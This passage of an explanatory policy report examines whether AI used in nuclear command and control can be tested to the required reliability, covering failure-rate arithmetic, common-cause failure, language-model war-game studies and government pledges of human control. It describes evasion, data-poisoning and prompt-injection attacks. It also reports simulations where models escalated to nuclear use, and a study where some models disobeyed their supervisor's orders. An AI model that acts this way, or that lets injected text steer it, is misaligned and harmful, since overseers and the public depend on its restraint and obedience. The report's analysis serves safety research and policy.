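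| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Fixing the fault creates a new program and may introduce a new fault, so strictly the engineers should start counting again.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester should expect to wait for a first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten. Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by recording how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extrapolating the trend.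 Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, that observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours. An observer who needs even odds on a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must essentially have believed, before the test began, that the program could run that long. With requirements this strict, most of the confidence has to come from sources other than testing.

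Testing takes far less time for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days for the same one-in-a-billion requirement. A program that assesses only actual missile launches is closer to this case than an aircraft's flight controls are, so the 340,000-year figure may not apply to it.

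Computers have also become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepts that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. But it points out that the doubt then moves to the simulator and to the "oracle" that decides whether each answer was right. This is a serious problem for missile warning, because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. A billion simulated attacks based on the same wrong guess about an adversary's missiles would show only how the program performs on that guess.

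Other industries have responded to the limit in different ways. As of 1993, according to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear power guidance did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from other equipment. Civil aviation at the time required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but it left software faults out of that figure and certified software based on good development practice.

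A good development process is weaker evidence than it seems. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and we know nothing else about the method, the same kind of reasoning gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of success. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too large to support a claim that the failure rate is one in a billion.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

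When a failure rate is too low to test directly, engineers can combine parts whose higher failure rates they can test. Wolfgang explains that a weapon component with a failure probability of one in a million is "almost impossible to verify", because the tests would use up far more components than the weapons programme would ever build. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is much easier to demonstrate. Warhead designers therefore put two safety systems, each with that failure rate, in series, so that an accident has to defeat both. If the two fail independently, their combined failure rate is one in a million.

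The word "independently" is crucial, as a second illustrative example shows. Two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or the same mistake in the specification. The probability of a joint failure becomes:

0.1 × (1 / 1,000) + (0.9 / 1,000)² ≈ 1 / 10,000

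The pair is now about 100 times more likely to fail than if its channels failed independently, and almost all the risk comes from the shared cause. A third channel would not help if the same cause disabled it too. To keep the chance of a shared failure below one in a million, fewer than one in 1,000 failures could have a common cause, and demonstrating this would be about as hard as testing the whole system. Engineers call this common-cause failure. For example, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the break-up damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one of its bombs, according to Weaver.

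The same arithmetic applies to missile warning. The classifier described earlier raised alarms that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real. If a second sensor of the same quality must confirm each alarm, and the two raise false alarms independently, a confirmed alarm is real 99.9% of the time. If a tenth of their false alarms share a cause, that falls to about 1%. The present two-sensor rule is valuable because few things cause false alarms in both an infrared telescope and a radar. But a single AI model that interpreted both feeds could reintroduce a shared cause, and so could two models trained on the same simulated launches.

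Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson found this in an experiment, described by Butler and Finelli, that ran 27 versions of one program, each by a different author, on a million inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so one version's failure makes another's more likely even if the programmers never communicated. Using several versions still improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

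When failures are rare, testing can hardly confirm that software versions fail independently, though it can refute it. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that they were independent. The calculated risk would then be hundreds of times too low.

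### Simple designs and formal proof

Sandia's engineers ran into the same problem soon after Walske set his limits. Bombs had survived fires and crashes, but there had been far too few of these accidents to support a failure rate, and no one could list every possible accident. When the engineers burned and crushed components, they found that circuit boards melted into new connections and that an impact could force a safety switch closed.

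They responded by making the weapon's behaviour easier to predict. In the resulting design, which Weaver and Wolfgang both describe, a barrier isolates the parts needed for a detonation from stray energy. A "strong link" in the barrier opens only for a complex signal that is extremely unlikely to arise by accident, and it locks permanently if it receives the wrong one. The weapon also needs a "weak link" inside the barrier to detonate. This link fails at a lower temperature than the barrier, so a fire disables the weapon before the barrier fails. The argument for safety depends on melting points and a few simple parts, so the engineers don't have to predict each accident. Adoption was slow, and in 1990 only half of the stockpile had these features.

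Software engineers follow a similar principle when they put safety functions in small, separate programs and change proven designs as little as possible. Weaver suggests that nuclear command and control could also use more fail-safe features. This would work well for launch equipment, which can stay off when it fails, but it is harder for a warning filter, which has no safe state under the always/never rule.

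In formal proof, an engineer proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, instead of testing a sample of inputs. An engineer could prove, for instance, that message-routing software never drops the backup routes for an order. Littlewood and Strigini identify two remaining doubts. The proof may contain an error, though better tools can reduce this risk. The specification may also fail to match the real world, which the proof cannot detect. Nobody can completely specify how every hostile missile will look to a sensor, so engineers train a classifier for this task instead.

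### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states apply the same kind of discipline to command and control. Governments would agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, then express this goal as a number, such as a probability of accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. A state could combine people, AI and older equipment however it liked, provided the whole system stayed below the limit.

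The model for showing that failures are extremely rare is American regulation of civil nuclear power. Regulators originally required particular safety features without working out how likely each accident was. A study in 1975 introduced methods for estimating those probabilities, and regulators used them more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that large releases of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan argue that a risk target adapts to new technology better than a list of required features. They regard the promise to keep a human in the loop as one such feature, which doesn't by itself guarantee any level of risk.

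The calculation would use an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Their example starts when an AI system invents ("hallucinates") data about a threat. The figures here are added for illustration. Suppose this happens once a year, automatic cross-checks miss it one time in 1,000, officers then miss it one time in 100, and a President who receives the false warning orders a launch one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 10 million per year, exactly at the ceiling. But if the officers are looking at the same false data and miss the error half the time, the risk is 50 times higher.

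The main objection is that no one can estimate such numbers credibly. Reactor analysts can draw on failure records for pumps and valves, but there are no such records of how often officers catch an AI system's mistake during a nuclear alert or how often a President would act on a false warning. Rowan warns in *A Perfect Record* that even existing risk assessments for nuclear weapons are subjective and may not adequately account for human error. She also notes that no warhead was launched by accident in the first 70 years of the nuclear age. By the 3/*n* rule, however, 70 years without an accidental launch only rule out a rate above about 4% per year, which is about 400,000 times the proposed ceiling.

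Experience in other industries supports the objection. In a talk titled *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observed that the expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation are "so often wrong". A ceiling might also be even harder to verify than a promise of human control, which Saltini and Pan themselves criticise as difficult to check. Washington and Beijing would each have to trust the other's calculations about classified systems, and small changes to the assumptions could move a result across the limit.

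Saltini and Pan accept that risk calculations handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to estimate the overall risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Littlewood and Strigini similarly see it as a benefit of probabilistic arguments about software in general that they can reveal when there are few grounds for confidence before deployment. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) takes a middle position. Ashmore shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but he doubts that doing so is always practical. He also warns that just following a standard can mean missing chances to reduce risk.

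The objection is a convincing reason not to use the ceiling as a pass mark, but a much weaker reason not to use event trees to compare designs. In the example above, giving the officers data that does not come through the AI system cuts the risk by a factor of 50, whether the system falsely reports a threat once or ten times a year.

Walske's limits are an encouraging precedent in one respect. Engineers couldn't test a whole warhead to one in a billion either, but the limit led them to choose designs whose safety they could support with simple tests and known physics. A ceiling on accidental-launch risk might have a similar effect if designers responded by keeping AI out of any position where the result depends on an error rate they cannot measure.

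## Why AI models are hard to test for nuclear use

The testing arithmetic above holds only if test inputs resemble real ones and the system in service is the one engineers tested. AI makes both conditions hard to meet. Some reasons apply to any system that learns from examples, including a classifier built only to identify missiles, while others mostly affect general-purpose models.

### Learning about an event that has never happened

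Engineers training a missile-warning classifier have plenty of real recordings of harmless events, and test flights and space launches show what a single missile looks like. But they have to simulate the data for a large nuclear attack.

If the classifier's harmless examples are real and its attacks are simulated, it can score well just by telling simulated data from real data. Suppose real radar tracks have gaps where the radar briefly lost the object, while the simulator produces unbroken tracks. The classifier may learn to treat tracks with gaps as harmless. Testing it on new simulated attacks wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those tracks are unbroken too. Engineers can add gaps to the simulation once they think of them, but without data from a real attack, they can't check what else they missed.

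General-purpose models learn mainly from text, and the available text on nuclear decisions is incomplete. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts probably never reach the training data. Training on this material could plausibly lead a model to favour escalation, though Panda and Reddie admit that any account of how models weigh such influences is very uncertain.

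### Crises that differ from the tests

A classifier's behaviour is hard to predict for inputs unlike its training examples. In a war, an adversary might jam radars, destroy some sensors and launch from unfamiliar places. A classifier that can only answer "missile" or "not a missile" would still give one of those answers, and might show high confidence. Its error rate on peacetime data would be a poor guide to its accuracy under those conditions.

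General-purpose models have a similar problem. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports an experiment at King's College London in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in simulated nuclear crises without a deadline, but escalated much further in crises with one. A tester who had tried only crises without a deadline would have thought the model was cautious.

### Inputs crafted by an adversary

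Random testing measures how often a system fails on random inputs, but an adversary can search for inputs that make it fail. If a classifier is wrong on one input in a million, an attacker with a copy of it could try 10 million variations in private, expect to find about ten that fool it, and use one of them every time. The 3/*n* bound from testing does not apply to such an attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

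This is an evasion attack. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, describes it alongside other attacks catalogued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In data poisoning, the adversary plants examples in the training data that create a hidden weakness. If only a particular trigger activates the weakness, tests without that trigger will miss it. Evasion and poisoning threaten both narrow and general-purpose systems. Prompt injection works on models that follow written instructions. The adversary hides a command in text that the model will read, such as a message they expect American intelligence to intercept and summarise.

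NIST judged in 2025 that attacks on AI models were more numerous and more powerful than the available defences. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment warns that such attacks could distort early warning or leak secrets, but gives no success rates. Isolating a network keeps out many attackers, but a warning sensor has to observe the adversary's missiles, so the adversary always controls part of what the sensor detects.

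### Uneven ability across similar tasks

This problem mostly concerns general-purpose models, which participants in the 2026 roundtable called "spiky". In one of Payne's games, Anthropic's Claude assessed that desperation might override its opponent's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but then forecast only a nuclear demonstration. The opponent instead threatened major cities. An officer who had found Claude's assessments perceptive might well have trusted its forecast too.

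A model's tendencies can be just as uneven across nuclear decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios covering escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation scenarios but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven, which a test of crisis behaviour would not have predicted. It is unclear whether this was bad advice, because the scenarios have no correct answers.

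### Answers that vary with wording

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question because it usually picks its words partly at random, whereas a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the possible answers. In escalation scenarios, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

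A few test runs can miss a dangerous response that a model gives only some of the time. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a tester who asks once will miss it 80% of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The operator of a deployed tool could make its answers more repeatable, but no better, by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The temperature was fairly high in this experiment. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers in escalation scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

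Changes to the question also affect the answers. On average, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the share by up to eight percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

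Language can make a much larger difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country deciding whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised that to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, gave 37%.

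That instruction doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and a cautious engineer might add it to a decision aid just to make the aid's reasoning easier to audit. The launch rates themselves deserve less weight. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game in which launching guaranteed victory. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

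### Updates that make test results obsolete

When programmers change conventional software, they can often trace which functions the change affects and focus new tests there. Retraining a neural network can alter all of its internal numbers at once, so good test results on the old version are weak evidence about the new one. This applies to narrow classifiers too, but their owners usually decide when to retrain them, whereas the supplier of a commercial general-purpose model decides when to update it.

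The research on nuclear crises already has this problem. In papers published in the same year, Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent tested Sonnet 4.6. A military user could keep using one tested version and accept that it will fall behind newer models, but DoD now wants the latest models deployed within 30 days of their public release. Even a model that stays the same needs new tests if someone changes its instructions or the documents and tools it can use.

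### How language models play nuclear crises

Researchers have used war games to look for dangerous behaviour in language models since at least 2024. That year, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which language models controlled eight fictional nations. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The nations could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Every model showed statistically significant escalation early on, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare.

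Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. The study is valuable because most later ones lack a comparison with humans. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and carried out simulated nuclear strikes, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

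The King's College London experiment is the best known of these games. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the early Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The researcher gave each action a number up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. The player who took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried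 a 5% to 15% risk of an "accident" that moved the player one to three steps further up the ladder.

A player counted as crossing a threshold if it ever reached a certain action or anything above it:

| Threshold | Lowest action that counted | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | One tactical strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
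| Strategic threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | Striking the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side made a nuclear signal in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95% of them. King's College London's announcement of the results, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), not quite accurately describes the 95% as the share of scenarios in which the models threatened nuclear strikes. A signal could be much milder than a threat to strike, as the first row of the table shows.

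Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure may be too high because it includes every action above a single tactical strike on the ladder, and two of those actions are threats. According to Payne, players made strategic threats three times without the nuclear use needed for the threats to have their full effect in the game.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower action that the accident rule raised to the highest level. Payne states this clearly but elsewhere describes GPT as "willing" to go that far. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out the inconsistency.

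The deadline effect is probably the most useful result for testers. GPT-5.2's median peak on the 1,000-point scale was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. But the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways. In one, failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, the regime's survival was at stake. Payne accepts that the experiment cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

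The rules also rewarded escalation. A player who made a concession would usually lose territory to one who didn't, which may help explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games under the same scoring and lost.

Another 2026 experiment, described in War on the Rocks, found much less escalation. In it, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute set their own goals. They avoided war in both games, although the first included nuclear demonstrations. Two games are far too few to overturn the King's result, but they suggest that a game's design strongly affects its outcome.

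Models chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, but this rate can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, which is the share of games that included nuclear use. An average King's game had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. Much of the apparent difference between the two results therefore comes from how they were counted, though they are still far apart.

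### What the games say about decision aids

Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will advise them more as the models improve (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

For tools of that kind, the games are useful for disproving claims of safety. If a usually restrained model turns aggressive in even one game, the claim that it is always restrained is false. Engineers can also rerun the games to check whether a new version behaves differently from the old one, or whether a harmless-looking instruction changes the advice.

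These games cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for a deployed AI aid, because each aid has its own instructions, documents and users. Jensen and colleagues advise testing each configuration separately. A deployed aid may also do a different job from the one tested in the games. An officer is more likely to ask for a summary of intelligence reports than for a decision about war. The danger in a summary is that it omits or invents something, which none of these games measures.

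It is also hard to say how much escalation is too much. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of escalation answers in the benchmark were for a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Without answers from human experts to the same questions, nobody can tell whether this is reckless or close to what a human adviser would recommend. The fixed answer options also slightly distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

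Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide data about models, not about how human leaders would behave in a crisis. This is a strong objection to using such games to forecast wars, but not to using them to test the models.

### Methods for assuring machine learning

The broadest method is the assurance case, or safety case, a written form of the assurance argument described earlier. Courtney calls it the gold standard for approving military AI. DoD's test manual divides testing into three stages: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, and the system in operation. It also requires government test data that is independent of the contractor's training data. This prevents a model from passing because it was trained on the test data, but it helps much less if both datasets come from simulators built on the same assumptions.

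An assurance case depends on the quality of its evidence, and Courtney finds that the American armed services have no common standard for that evidence. Each service decides for itself which statistical methods, sample sizes and adversarial tests are sufficient. DoD's manual also does not make deliberate attacks on the model a required phase of testing. A system could therefore pass its assurance case and still be easy for an adversary to fool.

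Courtney proposes matching the assurance effort to the risk. Targeting software would need a full assurance case, while intelligence aids and maintenance predictors that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review before another service adopted them. This would be sensible for most such tools, but the proposal sorts them by type, so the satellite-image software that feeds nuclear targeting would probably fall into the lighter category.

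Another approach, runtime limits, assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong and restricts the effects of its mistakes. A small conventional program checks each output and blocks any that breaks a rule. If AI chose the path for a launch order, for example, the program could reject any choice that dropped the backup routes. Engineers would then mainly have to verify this program, which is much easier than verifying the model.

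Limiting an AI model's outputs works when someone can say in advance which outputs are safe. In missile warning, reporting an attack and reporting no attack can both be dangerous mistakes, so a limit can protect against only one kind of error. For example, a rule that let the AI add alerts but never suppress one from the existing sensors would prevent it from hiding an attack those sensors had detected, but would not reduce false alarms.

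A related safeguard is to monitor a model after deployment. DoD's manual requires programs to detect and respond to changes in performance. This is practical for a maintenance predictor because inspections soon show whether its predictions were right. False alarms can also reveal errors in a missile-warning model, but there may never be a real attack to show whether the model would detect one.

Formal verification of neural networks extends the mathematical proofs described earlier to trained models. An engineer defines a region of possible inputs and proves that the output stays within set bounds everywhere inside it. For instance, one could try to prove that changing every reading in a recorded radar track by up to 1% never changes the classifier's answer. Such a proof would cover every manipulation within that limit, including ones that no tester thought of. It would not cover tracks outside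 the region, so the specification problem remains. The calculations also grow quickly with the size of the network, so these proofs are practical for small classifiers but not for networks as large as a modern chatbot.

Evaluating the human and the machine together is the only one of these methods that measures what reaches a commander. Because of automation bias, a model's error rate alone doesn't show how many of its errors an officer would catch. The Federation of American Scientists memo therefore recommends testing with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and using data like that of the real deployment, even if it is highly sensitive. It also recommends simulating attacks on the operators and the model at the same time. Planting errors in exercises could show how often officers catch them, but the crises would still be simulated, and officers who know they are in a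 drill may be more alert to tricks. Research on language models in nuclear crises has not reached this stage. Jensen and colleagues list both human-machine studies and a baseline of expert answers as future work.

After its 2026 roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a separate testing and assurance regime for AI in nuclear-related systems. It would cover reliability, adversarial failures and the performance of people working with AI. It would also cover specialised models and those on isolated networks, where a supplier's published test results may not apply. The Federation presented this as an option for discussion and did not claim that the participants had endorsed it.

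The obstacles above are a good argument for such a regime, since general-purpose evaluations don't test how a model behaves with damaged sensors or a ten-minute deadline. Its weak point would be deciding which conventional intelligence tools to include.

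## Whether a human in the loop can replace tested reliability

A simple answer to these testing problems is to have a person make every nuclear decision. A faulty AI aid could then give bad advice but could not launch anything, so it would need far less testing than a system that acts alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes the related argument that AI can benefit nuclear surety, planning and maintenance as long as people keep the critical judgments. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, now or later.

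The argument is sound for one kind of accident, since a model with no connection to launch equipment can't launch a missile. But Saltini and Pan wrote in War on the Rocks that ruling out that kind of accident does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. A person can still order a launch after receiving false information.

How much testing the person can replace depends on how many of the AI's mistakes that person catches. Suppose planners will accept one false attack warning reaching the President every 1,000 years. The 3/*n* rule then gives the failure-free running time the AI would need for 95% confidence:

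| False warnings that officers miss | False warnings the AI may produce | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | One per 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Half | One per 500 years | 1,500 years |
| One in 100 | One per 10 years | 30 years |

Good officers therefore greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. But "one in 100" is also a failure rate that someone has to measure. By the same rule, officers would have to catch about 300 planted false warnings in a row to demonstrate it. Until someone runs that test, we don't know which row of the table applies.

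The table also covers only false warnings. If the AI fails to report a real attack, an officer who relies on it has nothing to review, so a human veto does little to satisfy the "always" half of the always/never rule.

### Time to decide

Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, notes that leaders might have days or weeks to consider nuclear use in some crises but only minutes in others, such as a launch on warning. He warns that in a real crisis they may have no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. The case for relying on human judgment is therefore weaker in short crises, which NC3 designers worry about most, than in slow ones.

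Faster AI analysis could lengthen the time available, as some participants in the 2025 workshop hoped, but that helps only if the command uses the saved minutes for checking. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, argued in July 2026 that AI may instead speed up operations, leaving people less time to oversee decisions and the plans behind them. For example, if a President received new options in a couple of minutes, as Cotton has wished, planners would lose most of the couple of hours they now have to find a mistake in an option.

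In cyber operations, a human may become involved too late to prevent an exchange. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. Leaders would make every later decision themselves, but they would be reacting to an exchange that no one had ordered.

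### Information from another source

An officer can catch an AI system's mistake only by comparing its output with other information. If all the officer's information has passed through the same model, one fault can corrupt both the output and the information used to check it.

Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped their information, a problem that a rule about launch decisions cannot solve. An image-recognition model might label vehicles at a missile base, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarise the reports on that base, and a briefer might put the summary on a slide. A person handles the information at every stage, yet the President sees a slide with no sign that a model was involved. If the same summary goes into two other briefings, one error can look like three sources that agree.

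People may also have less separate information with which to check AI output. Kimball quotes a March 2026 statement to Congress in which STRATCOM's commander wrote that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" of interpreting large streams of data. This goes well beyond the command's earlier talk of exploring technologies, but in the quoted passage the commander does not name a tool or say that AI assesses missile warnings. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool could be very useful, but an analyst who saw only the combined picture would have no separate information to check it against.

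Decision aids can also narrow what a person considers. Kimball describes leaders receiving a menu of responses devised by algorithms. The President could choose any response on the menu, but not a sensible one the software left out, unless an adviser happened to think of it.

### Willingness to overrule the machine

Even people with time and good information may defer to a machine. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants in a simulated flight task had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid monitored better. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

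The largest experiment in a national security setting suggests that people's deference to AI depends on how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. People's use of the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

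If the same pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors by giving them just enough knowledge to trust the tool. But the survey participants were members of the public, and the flight task took place in a laboratory. Neither experiment measured the share of false warnings that a trained missile-warning crew would miss, so neither shows which row of the table above applies.

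Evidence from real operations is less controlled. Agahi cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. The case shows how bad the consequences can be, but one strike isn't enough to tell whether the error came from deference to AI or whether people would have made it with the same intelligence.

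Officers sometimes overrule machines, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning to be false. Overruling a machine takes skill as well as nerve, and officers may lose that skill if software does the routine work. The Senate Armed Services Committee seems to share this concern, as its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require an assessment of how AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills".

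### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises about human control, and the wording matters. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the relevant part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, and Kimball's speech collects most of the other texts:

| Commitment | Key wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a President can change |
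| Working paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not weaken the rule "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Enacted as a statement of policy, with no penalty or test |
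| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nonbinding |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems that use AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" | Urges states to adopt such policies, but does not bind them |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Statement of national policy |
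| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Statement of national policy |

The most important difference is between *informing* a decision and *making* it. If an AI system wrote the only warning summary and no one checked it, a President who acted on it would still have kept the human control over the decision that Biden and Xi promised. Section 1638's rule about executing the President's decisions would also be met, provided people carried out the order. The posture review is stricter because it also requires a person in the actions that inform the President. But an analyst who reads the summary and forwards it might satisfy even that wording. None of the phrases in the table requires that the person have a minimum amount of time, a second source, or a record of catching mistakes.

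States have sometimes retreated from the stronger wording. The original 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on responsible military AI said governments should keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The version now in force doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The 2022 working paper covers both informing and executing these decisions but, as Shanahan points out, doesn't mention AI.

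Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and public accounts of the talks differ. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. As reported, the new language is broader but vaguer than the 2024 statement and doesn't single out nuclear weapons.

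Other countries would find it hard to check even a precise promise of human control. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that states may have no way to verify that people control another country's nuclear weapons. Kimball reports that the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each applies "human in the loop" in practice, and that informal UN exchanges on military AI under Resolution 80/58 have been inconclusive.

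### The Senate's proposed ban

Congress could turn part of the American promise into a binding rule. The Senate committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would bar autonomous systems and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists separate sections on policy for autonomous weapons and AI, and on human oversight of the use of force.

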